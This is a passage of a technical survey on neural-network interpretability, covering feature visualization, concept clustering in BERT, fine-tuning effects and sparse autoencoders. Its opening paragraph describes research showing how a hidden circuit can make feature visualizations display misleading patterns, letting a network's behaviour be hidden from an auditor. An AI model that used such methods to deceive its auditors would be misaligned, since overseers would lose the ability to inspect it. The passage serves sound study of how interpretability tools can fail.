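*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. When the input is a photograph, a unit responds to feathers as usual. During feature visualization, the circuit makes the unit respond to a different pattern, so the visualization shows a doughnut. Changing every visualization in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A developer could use this method to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor.

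Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unmodified network, which matters more for ordinary use. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it produced with those produced by real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic cat differed from those for real cats about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated things did. They became more similar only in the last third. An image can therefore produce the right output even though the earlier layers process it quite differently from a photograph.

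Feature visualization is also limited because it looks for the input that produces a unit's strongest response, which reveals little about the unit's responses to other inputs. For example, if a unit's response rises from 0 to 1 as stripes become clearer, its response to half-clear stripes could be 0.01 or 0.99. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, even with examples of a unit's strongest and weakest responses, one can't reliably predict its response to other inputs without knowing much more about the unit.

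They tested units in the last layer, whereas an atlas visualizes averages of real activations, often from the middle of the network, so atlas icons may do better or worse. One could check by running an icon back through the network and comparing its activations with those of the real patches in its cell, including in earlier layers.

Until someone does this, it is best to treat an icon as a suggestion about what to test, which is how Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations. The baseball result doesn't depend on the icon being accurate, because the researchers tested their guess with a real image of a baseball. Fel and colleagues' graph and SemanticLens use real images, so this objection doesn't apply to them. But Geirhos and colleagues note that people can also manipulate a network so that its real example images are misleading.

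## What concepts appear when language model representations are clustered?

Researchers can cluster a language model's activations much as they cluster an image network's, except that each vector represents a word in a sentence instead of a patch of a photograph. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) did this for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. The paper defines a concept as a group of words related by spelling, grammar or meaning. This definition is still in use, for example in the 2025 survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

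### From words to clusters

The version of BERT they studied has 12 layers, and each layer gives every word a vector of 768 numbers. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" has one vector in "river bank" and another in "bank loan".

Dalvi and colleagues took 250,000 random sentences, about 5 million words, from a collection of news published in 2018. They removed grammatical words such as "the" and "of", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than 10 times. This left about 210,000 word occurrences. BERT splits many rare words into pieces, so they averaged the pieces' vectors.

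They then clustered each layer separately with agglomerative hierarchical clustering. The algorithm starts with every occurrence in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters that are cheapest to merge. The cost is the increase in squared distances from words to their cluster centres. For clusters A and B, with *n* members and centres μ, it is

cost = (n_A × n_B) / (n_A + n_B) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

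The penalty for merging two single words at a distance of 1 is 0.5, compared with 50 for merging two clusters of 100 words at the same distance. The algorithm therefore tends to merge stray words before it merges large clusters.

The researchers stopped merging at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by trial because two standard methods for finding the best number gave unreliable results. The order of the merges forms a tree, which shows which clusters would have merged next.

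### Are the clusters meaningful?

Three annotators looked at 279 random clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They decided whether each cluster was meaningful and, if so, gave it one or more labels. They then decided whether the cluster and its sibling in the tree would make a meaningful group together.

After the annotators' disagreements were settled, 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) counted as meaningful, as did 142 of the 187 sibling pairs (76%). The annotators' answers about clusters matched the final decision 92% of the time on average. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because two people who each said yes to 87% of clusters at random would agree about 78% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, was 0.61 for clusters and 0.64 for sibling pairs.

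Even these values probably overstate the agreement between annotators, because they measure each person's agreement with the final decision, which partly reflects that person's own answer. People may also see a relation between unrelated words. Showing them random groups of words would reveal how often this happens.

The annotators produced 174 different labels, 152 of them about meaning. Dalvi and colleagues used the labelled clusters to build a larger dataset, BERT ConceptNet. Assigning new words to the nearest cluster centre worked poorly because the clusters had irregular shapes, so they trained a classifier instead. It had 75% precision on held-out examples, which they raised by keeping only assignments with a confidence of at least 0.97. They then ran the classifier on two million more sentences, where it assigned the annotators' labels to 997,195 word occurrences.

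### Spelling, grammar and meaning

The words in some clusters are related in more than one way. One cluster contains superlative adjectives that end in "-est", and another contains hyphenated adjectives. Many of the other clusters group words by quite specific meanings, such as places in Germany, sea animals, or the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

Two sibling clusters contain decimal numbers, with percentages in one (as in "9.6%") and sums of money in the other (as in "9.6 billion Euros"). Both would get the standard grammatical tag "cardinal number", so a researcher testing for known categories could easily miss the difference.

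Another cluster puts "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also includes "housekeeping" from a headline unrelated to women, about welfare staff who uncovered an error in disability benefits. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT learned from its training data to associate these jobs with women. They warn that such associations could make decisions unfair, for example if a model that assesses loans relied on an applicant's background. The cluster is a good reason to test whether BERT's predictions depend on this association, but it doesn't show that they do.

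### Matching clusters to known categories

People can label only a few hundred clusters, so researchers also compare clusters with existing categories automatically. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, did this for seven models with a method called ConceptX. A program first tags every word occurrence with its part of speech, spelling features, and categories from dictionaries such as WordNet, which groups words by meaning. A cluster *c* then matches a category *z* if

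(number of words in *c* that belong to *z*) / (number of words in *c*) ≥ 0.9

The share of matching clusters ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. Spelling partly explains XLM-RoBERTa's high share, because multilingual models divide words into many short pieces, and words with a piece in common often ended up in the same cluster. So a higher share doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned more grammar. XLNet also does better than BERT on a common set of language tasks, despite fewer matches.

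Small clusters match linguistic categories too easily. Sajjad and colleagues note that a cluster containing only "good" and "great" would count as a match for "adjective". If 40% of words were nouns, a random pair would match "noun" 16% of the time, but a random group of ten would do so less than 0.2% of the time. One standard method for choosing the number of clusters led to many clusters of fewer than five words, while another led to just 10 clusters in total. The researchers settled on 1,000 clusters and got similar patterns with 600.

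Clusters that match no category are often easy to understand. Some combine words from different grammatical categories, such as countries and the related adjectives, and one contains the past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of clusters in BERT's last layer that matched a tag rose from 30% to 50%. They also found a cluster of compound words that matched no category, and others in which they saw no pattern.

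### How the clusters change with depth

BERT's vectors before the first of its 12 layers carry almost no information about the rest of the sentence. Many clusters of these vectors contain words that share a string of letters, partly because averaging the vectors of a word's pieces gives similar results for words that share a piece. Clusters that match dictionary groups, such as family relations, are also most common in these vectors and in the early layers.

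Clusters based on word endings are most common in the lower-middle layers. Unlike most strings of letters, endings often carry grammatical information, as when "-ful" turns a noun into an adjective. Clusters match parts of speech and other grammatical categories best in the middle and higher layers. This makes sense because a word's grammatical category can depend on context. For example, "watch" can be a noun or a verb, and only the surrounding words show which.

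Sajjad and colleagues found broadly the same order in most of their models. ALBERT was the exception. It changed much less with depth, probably because it reuses the same weights in every layer.

### What fine-tuning does

*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) examines how the clusters change with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a specific task. It compares BERT, ALBERT and XLM-RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning, using 600 clusters per layer and a stricter matching threshold of 95%.

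After BERT learned to classify sentences as positive or negative, its lower layers kept many of their original clusters, but its top layers kept almost none. Fewer than 5% of the clusters in the final layers matched a part of speech. When BERT instead learned to identify parts of speech, about 84% matched, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the original model. The last layers therefore seem to be organised around the task.

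Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive or negative if at least 95% of its word occurrences came from sentences with that sentiment. The original models had neither kind, but both were common in the last layers of models fine-tuned to classify sentiment. Models fine-tuned to detect hate speech developed similar clusters, but those fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another did not, perhaps because that task depends less on individual words.

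A positive cluster may contain words that are not themselves positive. By the last layer, the vector for "film" in a favourable review may contain information about the whole review, so "film" could be grouped into a positive cluster.

The researchers tested whether the words affect predictions by adding them, one at a time, to the start of sentences from the opposite class. They used the five most effective clusters for each class. Adding the words reversed 41–45% of predictions in BERT's sentiment model and 69–77% in ALBERT's. In ALBERT's hate speech model, words from toxic clusters in the last layer caused 91.5% of harmless sentences to be classified as toxic, while words from non-toxic clusters never caused a toxic sentence to be classified as harmless.

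These results show that single words can strongly influence the models' predictions. But adding a slur to a harmless sentence may make it hateful, so some of the new predictions may be correct. The test also changes the text rather than the activations, so it can't show that the models rely on the clusters themselves. One would need to compare the effect with that of words from an ordinary list of insults or praise.

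### Labelling clusters with a language model

A language model can suggest labels for clusters that match no existing category. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT to label clusters they had found with hierarchical clustering. Earlier work relied on annotated text or human annotators, which limited how much of a model researchers could interpret. But a label can sound plausible without fitting most of the words in a cluster, so people still need to check a sample.

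*ConceptX* (2022) describes a tool that automatically labels clusters by matching them to known categories and also lets people annotate them.

### Faster clustering and larger models

Hierarchical clustering needs the distance between every pair of words, or about 20 billion distances for 200,000 words. This took around 400 GB of memory, and doubling the number of words would roughly quadruple it. K-means only compares each word with the cluster centres, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of words.

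Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, tested whether the cheaper algorithm finds equally good concepts. They also tried the leaders algorithm, which first merges words that are very close together and then applies hierarchical clustering to the merged groups. They used versions of BERT fine-tuned on tasks with known categories, since a good algorithm should recover those categories. For parts of speech in the last layer, the results were:

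| Algorithm | Word occurrences | Clusters that match a tag | Tags with a matching cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

K-means did at least as well on the same data and better with more data. The second measure is lenient because a tag counts as found even if the only cluster matching it contains a small fraction of the words with that tag.

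The result is surprising given that Dalvi and colleagues had trouble assigning words to the nearest centre, which is what k-means does. The difference may arise because Hawasly and colleagues tested broad categories in models trained to separate them. K-means might do worse on narrower, irregular groups in the original model. Its speed is still a strong reason to use it, since more data made a larger difference than the choice between k-means and leaders.

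Hawasly and colleagues also applied k-means to Llama 2, a generative model that Meta released in 2023. With more data, the clusters covered 26% more of the parts of speech. Results from BERT may not apply to generative models. BERT uses the words on both sides of a number, so its vector for "9.6" can depend on whether "%" or "billion" comes next. A generative model processes text from left to right, so at "9.6" it can only predict the next word from the text so far.

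More recent work uses vector quantization, which replaces each activation with an entry from a learned list. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) looks for concepts across layers instead of clustering each layer separately, and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) proposes quantization as an alternative to clustering that needs less compute. For large generative models, many researchers now use sparse autoencoders instead.

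### Do different languages share concepts?

Sajjad and colleagues included two multilingual models but used only English news, so their results can't show whether "dog" and the German "Hund" belong to the same concept. Clustering words from both languages together could show whether translations land in the same cluster.

Separate clusters for German and English would not prove that the concepts differ between the languages. Suppose every German vector equals its English translation's vector plus the same constant shift. If the shift is large, clustering will separate the languages completely, even though subtracting the shift from any German vector gives the vector of its English translation.

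*Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) tests whether a linear map can relate the vectors of corresponding concepts in different languages. The maps were very accurate for larger models, but less accurate when the vectors came from prompts. This suggests that the models arrange concepts similarly across languages, whether or not the languages' words would fall into the same clusters.

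*When Meanings Meet* (2026) provides more direct evidence by changing the activations. It takes activations from a prompt that asks for a translation of one word and inserts them into another prompt. If the model then translates the first prompt's word into the second prompt's target language, the activations must represent the word's meaning in a form that works for both languages. The study repeated this at many points during the training of EuroLLM, a multilingual model, and found that shared concepts appeared early. How well a language aligned with these concepts depended on its share of the training data.

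### One cluster per word

Each word occurrence belongs to a single cluster, although it may have several properties. For example, an occurrence of "Berlin" can be a German place name, a capitalised word and the first word of its sentence. Annotators can give a cluster several labels, but this helps only if its words share all those properties.

A tree of clusters does not solve the problem either. It can place German cities within cities, and cities within places, because each group is contained in the next. But it can't also put all the first words of sentences in one group, because that group would partly overlap with the others. If the tree separates words by meaning first, the first words of sentences will be scattered over many branches.

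The choice of words also affects which concepts appear. Different occurrences of the same word often have similar vectors, so a very common word could fill whole clusters by itself. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this by excluding words that occurred more than 10 times in 5 million. Many rare words in news are names, which may be why so many of their labels are about nationalities, sports and celebrities. Sajjad and colleagues instead kept words that occurred at least 10 times and used up to 10 occurrences of each. When they repeated the analysis with rarer words, the main patterns stayed the same, but the matches with dictionary categories changed slightly, which they attributed to the larger number of proper nouns.

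Excluding grammatical words also prevents a search from finding concepts for what those words do. "But" and "without", for example, can reverse the sentiment of a sentence.

### From clusters to single predictions

In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), Yu, Dalvi and colleagues use clusters to explain individual predictions. Their method, LACOAT, has four steps:

1. Cluster the activations of words in the training data.
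2. For a new input, find the words that contributed most to the prediction.
3. Assign the activation of each of these words to one of the clusters.
4. Have a language model turn the clusters and the input into a written explanation.

An ordinary attribution method might show only that "sharp" mattered in a film review. LACOAT could also show that its activation clusters with those of words praising acting, not words for knives. This should help when a word has several meanings, as long as the cluster is coherent. In the last layer of three sentiment models, 78% of the clusters for BERT, 95% for RoBERTa and 94% for XLM-RoBERTa came from sentences of only one class. For Llama 2's chat version, the figure was 67%. A cluster separated mainly by class may add little to the explanation beyond the prediction itself.

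*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023), a method for text classifiers, represents each activation as a mix of concepts instead of assigning it to one cluster. It applies NMF to the classifier's last layer, so a restaurant review could have a high coefficient for "good food" and a smaller one for "slow service". Like CRAFT, it uses Sobol indices to rank the concepts by how much they matter to the prediction. It then measures how much each part of the text contributes to each concept, treating the model as a black box.

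Jourdan and colleagues tested the method on sentiment tasks, including reviews that rate several aspects of a product. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports that the method's concepts matched human concepts better than those found by earlier methods. But NMF can still merge concepts at the last layer, as it sometimes did in CRAFT.

With LACOAT, the importance score belongs to the word, not the cluster. "Sharp" may matter to a prediction for some reason other than what it shares with the rest of its cluster. A more direct test is to remove the cluster's concept vector *c* from the activation *a* and check whether the prediction changes. LACOAT originally did this by subtraction, *a* − *c*. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* uses a projection instead:

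*a* − ((*a* · *c*) / (*c* · *c*)) *c*

Suppose the concept vector *c* is (2, 0) and *a* is (3, 1). Subtracting *c* from *a* gives (1, 1), which still has a component along *c*, while projecting out *c* gives (0, 1), which has none. If *a* is (1, 1), subtraction removes too much and gives (−1, 1), but projection again gives (0, 1).

Projecting out a cluster's direction may remove more information than the cluster's label suggests. If a cluster of words about acting comes only from positive reviews, its centre probably represents both acting and positive sentiment. Removing that direction could reverse the model's prediction even if the model didn't use the information about acting.

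## How do sparse autoencoder features relate to concepts found by older methods?

Clustering puts each occurrence of a word in a single group, even if the word has several properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors from a dictionary that often contains thousands, so it can give each property its own coefficient.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

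An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network, which they leave unchanged. Its first part, the encoder, turns an activation *a* into a list of coefficients *z*. Its second part, the decoder, turns the coefficients into a rebuilt activation *â*:

*z* = ReLU(W_enc *a* + b_enc)

*â* = W_dec *z* + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is a concept vector. A concept vector and its coefficient make up one SAE feature.

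Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients and pushes most coefficients to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer active. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a common alternative, TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients for each activation.

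The dictionary is large because a layer may store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and finding them all requires more concept vectors than dimensions. Without a penalty on the coefficients, a dictionary this large could reconstruct every activation perfectly by treating each channel as its own concept. The penalty discourages this solution because most activations would need many coefficients. The method assumes that any one image patch contains only a few concepts, even though the whole collection of photographs may contain thousands.

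One example is the two-dimensional layer that stores three concepts 120 degrees apart, as the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, the encoder uses the same vectors as its weights, all the constants are zero, and λ is 0.1.

| Concepts in the input | Activation | Coefficients | Rebuilt activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
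| First at strength 2, second at strength 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9 |

The SAE rebuilds the first activation exactly. In the second activation, the overlap between the two vectors cancels the second concept's dot product, so its coefficient is zero even though the concept is present. Coefficients of 2 and 1 would rebuild the activation exactly and give a loss of only 0.3. Other encoder weights could correct for the overlap with the second concept, but they would give wrong coefficients for inputs that combine the first concept with the third.

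### What changes from k-means and NMF

| | K-means | NMF | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scope in image networks | One class | One class | All the data |
| Usual dictionary size | Dozens | Dozens or fewer | Thousands |
| Concepts per activation | One | Several | A few |
| Coefficients for a new input | Find the nearest centre | Solve an optimization problem | Run the encoder once |
| Negative activations | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

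The differences in the first two rows come from how researchers usually applied the older methods, not from limits of the methods themselves. Schrodi and colleagues used one NMF dictionary of 3,000 concepts for all of ImageNet, and Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's words into 1,000 groups. A shared dictionary makes it easier to see whether two classes use the same concept. With ACE, researchers needed a second round of clustering to tell.

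The encoder is the larger change. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encoder replaces a separate optimization for every activation with a single pass, at the risk of worse coefficients, as in the second row of the numerical example. The single pass makes it practical to process millions of activations. Locating a concept in an image is also simpler, because ordinary backpropagation works through the encoder, whereas CRAFT needed implicit differentiation.

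SAEs, k-means and NMF share their most important assumption, that an activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors. All three fit the factorization equation that Fel and colleagues identified. If the network combines two concepts in some other way, none of these methods has a term for the combination. Like NMF, the usual SAE also weights all errors in reconstructing the activation equally, and researchers still have to choose its settings and name the concepts it finds.

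### Comparisons on the same activations

There is little direct evidence on whether SAEs find better concepts than older methods in image networks. Fel and colleagues showed the three most important concepts that each method, including an SAE, found for the "rabbit" class of a ResNet50. They considered the NMF concepts particularly easy to interpret. This comparison covered only one class, and their measurements did not include the SAE.

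Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared SAEs and PCA more systematically on text in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and trained SAEs and PCA on different collections of texts. Between 26% and 59% of an SAE's concept vectors closely matched one in an SAE trained on other data. For PCA, at most 15% did, with a median of 1%.

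PCA is a weak baseline here, since it was also by far the least stable method in Fel and colleagues' tests. Semi-NMF, which can handle the negative values in these embeddings, would have been a stronger baseline.

They also compared dictionary sizes. When they increased the number of k-means clusters, the clusters became strictly smaller. Larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as small ones and added narrow ones. K-means can't do this because it puts each text in only one cluster. A text about John Coltrane can belong to "music", "jazz" or "John Coltrane", but not all three. The largest SAE for one of the models had a separate feature for each.

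### What a large dictionary found in DINOv2

DINOv2 is a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. It represents an image as a set of vectors called tokens. Most tokens stand for patches, one summarises the whole image, and four "register" tokens have no fixed location. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million ImageNet images. The SAE used only eight features per token but accounted for more than 88% of the variance. To make the features more repeatable, the researchers required every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, as in convex NMF.

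They then trained simple linear models on DINOv2's activations for three tasks and checked which features each task used. For classification, the top features for several animals included one that was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Unlike a background detector, this feature stopped being active when the researchers removed the animal from the image. They called such features "Elsewhere" concepts.

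A heatmap for an "Elsewhere" concept would highlight grass and sky, and a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network recognises rabbits by their background. Heatmaps from NMF and clustering can lead to the same error. They show where a concept is active, but a transformer passes information between patches, so the cause may be somewhere else in the image.

The 50 most important features for segmentation (outlining objects) all followed edges. The features for estimating depth fell into three main groups, which responded to converging lines, shadows, and changes between fine and smooth texture. The third group resembles the high-low frequency detectors that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. Hundreds of features were active only on the register tokens and seemed to represent properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur. A search over cut-out segments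 would be unlikely to find these.

Other results fit the theory of superposition less well. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that concept vectors are nearly perpendicular and that each concept is rarely active. But the SAE's vectors overlapped more than random ones, and three features, indicating whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image, were active throughout the dataset. Some pairs of vectors, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. An SAE needs two features for such a pair because its coefficients can't be negative, whereas PCA could represent both with one direction.

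*Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE on the image features of CLIP, the image-and-text network that SemanticLens uses. This lets the method name concepts automatically by comparing them with a large vocabulary, which saves a great deal of labelling. If no word describes a concept, however, the method may still name it after the closest word.

### Features in language models

Peng, Movva and colleagues report that early SAEs, trained on a single-layer language model, had features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Later SAEs worked on much larger models. They also list a feature for the Byzantine Empire that is active on English, French and Spanish descriptions of it. This is more direct evidence of a concept shared across languages than clustering gives, because a constant shift between languages could hide a shared concept from clustering.

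People can't inspect thousands of features by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe them. They give it some texts with high coefficients for a feature and some with low ones, and ask what the first group has in common. They can then have a model mark which new texts contain the described concept, and check whether the marks agree with the coefficients. This check catches many of the plausible but wrong labels that were a risk when ChatGPT named clusters.

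The features also depend on the texts used for training. SAEs trained on speeches in the US Congress had features for the national debt, for postal reform, and for people named Katie or Kathryn.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger SAE replace one broad feature in a smaller SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain it with a network that represents "pet", "dog" and "cat". Suppose their vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and a text about a dog has the activation pet + dog. The sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the coefficients. With separate features for "pet" and "dog", the SAE uses two coefficients of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. With one feature of length 1 that points along pet + dog, it uses a single coefficient of 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ.

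The loss is therefore lower if the SAE has one feature for pet + dog and another for pet + cat. Each feature exactly reconstructs the activations for its texts. Both features' vectors still contain the information about pets, but no feature is active for pets in general, so someone who searched the dictionary for a "pet" feature could wrongly conclude that the network has no such concept.

Absorption is harder to notice. The broad feature remains in the dictionary but is inactive on some examples of its concept, because a narrower feature's direction already includes the broad one. For example, a dictionary might contain one feature for "pet" and another whose direction combines "pet" and "dog". The "pet" feature would then be active for cats and hamsters but not for dogs. A person who looked only at its strongest examples would label it "pets" and miss the exception.

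The SAEs on Google's Gemini embedding model show a similar pattern with spelling. The table gives the share of examples with each two-letter prefix that activated the best feature for the letter "a":

| Number of SAE features | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 features, the vectors for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained some of the general "a" direction, so the "a" feature was often inactive for those prefixes. NMF can also blend or split concepts when the number of concepts changes, but in SAEs the preference for fewer active features encourages this blending even when the dictionary describes the activations perfectly.

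### Do larger dictionaries solve the problem?

The "a" feature recovered in the largest SAE, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg had predicted. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few basic vectors, which they call atoms. They prove that, if the inputs contain a rich enough range of combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many vectors for some input.

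The researchers illustrate the intuition with a comparison to vocabulary. A person who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for both. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, one for the combination and one for the missing pavement, so separate words are more efficient in the long run. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE that is too small for all the atoms should still find the most common ones.

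To test the theory, the researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the embeddings of 90 million texts. If the theory is right, many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the concept vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 features did when matched by direction. Matching features by the texts that activated them instead gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

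Two vectors counted as a match if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Few of the matches can be due to chance, because random vectors in a space with 3,072 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

The results are good evidence that splitting is not inevitable, and they suggest that SAE size is only part of the cause. The drop for "a" disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per text as the largest. If splitting appears, allowing more active features is therefore worth trying before training a larger dictionary.

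The researchers use the features in the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they analyse the smaller SAEs, but these features may not be atoms, because an even larger SAE might split them again. They tested only models that produce one vector for a whole text, and say the predictions still need testing on activations inside language models, where changing the random seed alone can change which features an SAE finds.

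### What each encoder can find

SAEs also differ in how their encoders set coefficients to zero, which affects the concepts they can represent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual encoders as a linear step followed by a move to the nearest allowed list of coefficients. If the linear step gives (2, −1, 0.5), ReLU allows any list of non-negative numbers and returns (2, 0, 0.5). TopK with *k* = 1 allows only one positive number and returns (2, 0, 0).

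A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose a network represents three concepts as vectors of length 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction. If one side of a flat boundary contains the point at 2, it also contains the point at 1 or 3, so no ReLU feature can be active for the middle concept alone. JumpReLU, a variant that sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero, has the same problem.

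TopK keeps only the k largest features for each activation, and Hindupur and colleagues show that each feature is then active within a range of angles. This allows some curved boundaries but doesn't separate concepts whose activations differ only in length. Using the same number of features for every activation suits a layer whose concepts all have the same number of dimensions, but networks seem to contain concepts with different numbers of dimensions. A single direction may be enough to represent whether a statement is true, whereas earlier research found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

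Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data and on activations from real models, and reported that SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. They also designed an SAE called SpaDE that allows for both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it found concepts that the others missed. So a dictionary may lack a feature for a concept because of the encoder used. The choice between SAEs matters much as the choice between k-means and NMF does.

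*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts ordinary SAEs, where concepts are directions and coefficients can grow without limit, with dictionaries whose concepts are points. These dictionaries reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few points. K-means is the extreme case, in which a single point gets all the weight.

Fel, Wang and colleagues hypothesise that tokens in DINOv2 are sums of averages. For example, a token could be an average of points for animals, plus an average of points for colours, plus an average of points for textures. Transformers could produce such sums naturally, because each attention head computes a weighted average and the layer adds the results. The hypothesis would explain some of the overlap between features.

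### Neighbouring patches

An SAE for images usually treats every patch separately, so shuffling the patches of a photograph wouldn't change the loss, just as shuffling the rows of the activation table doesn't change the result of NMF. Mencattini and colleagues argue that treating patches as independent is a poor assumption for images because objects and surfaces usually cover several adjacent patches. They showed that a patch's neighbours predict its activation in DINOv2 better than the same number of random patches from the same image do.

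They argue that this fragments concepts across features. A feature for grass may be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other features represent the same grass. Their Spatial-SAE splits each patch's coefficients into a smooth part, estimated from the surrounding patches, and a local part for what remains, such as edges and small objects. The loss penalises differences between neighbouring patches in the smooth part and similarities between them in the local part.

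The researchers compared the two designs on synthetic images with known concepts, using 300 matched runs for each of four encoder types. Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in every run with TopK and in about 85% of runs with ReLU, but its reconstruction was worse in all of these runs. With JumpReLU, it was better at both recovery and reconstruction, so the two goals don't always conflict.

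One test on DINOv2 found the feature that best matched each class of object or surface in a labelled collection of scenes, and scored it as a percentage of the score of a linear classifier trained on the labels. With TopK, the result rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. A language model that was not told which SAE had produced each feature also rated the new features as more consistent.

This is a useful improvement for finding objects and surfaces. But the labels are regions that people outlined, so features that fill a region score better. Most of the loss in reconstruction was in fine detail, where edges are, and edge features mattered most for segmentation in Fel, Wang and colleagues' study. The local part should preserve edges, but a score based on outlined regions can't measure whether it does.

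### When do overlapping features interfere?

Superposition implies that concept vectors overlap, and researchers usually measure the overlap by the angle between them. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that an overlap matters only if both features are active for the same input. For two features *i* and *j*, they define effective interference as

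Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × average of zᵢzⱼ

where *d* stands for a concept vector of length 1 and *z* for its coefficient. If the features are never active together, the average is zero, however similar their vectors are.

In the three-concept example, the first two vectors have a dot product of −0.5. With coefficients of 2 and 1, they separately contribute 4 and 1 to the squared length of the activation, and their interaction contributes 2 × (−0.5) × 2 × 1 = −2, for a total of 3. Interactions between NMF concepts can't be negative, because vectors without negative entries never have a negative dot product.

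Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE, each with 16,384 features, on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the most restricted type, which used the same vectors in the encoder and decoder, the overall overlap between vectors increased during training while effective interference fell from its peak. Training therefore seems to separate features that are often active together and leave others overlapping, so a narrow angle between two vectors is not necessarily a problem.

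In the more common design, where the encoder has its own weights, interactions between features accounted for roughly 40–50% of the squared length of the rebuilt activations, counting positive and negative interactions alike. One therefore can't divide the size of an activation neatly among its features. Contributions to a linear class score, such as those ICE computes, still add up exactly. Costa and Tolooshams caution that their measure doesn't show whether features are easy to interpret or affect the model's behaviour.

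### Are SAEs useful in practice?

The main doubts about SAEs come from comparisons with simpler methods, which Peng, Movva and colleagues summarise. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of classifier on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and the other on the coefficients of an SAE for the same model. The classifier trained on SAE coefficients did no better, even when there were few examples or some labels were wrong.

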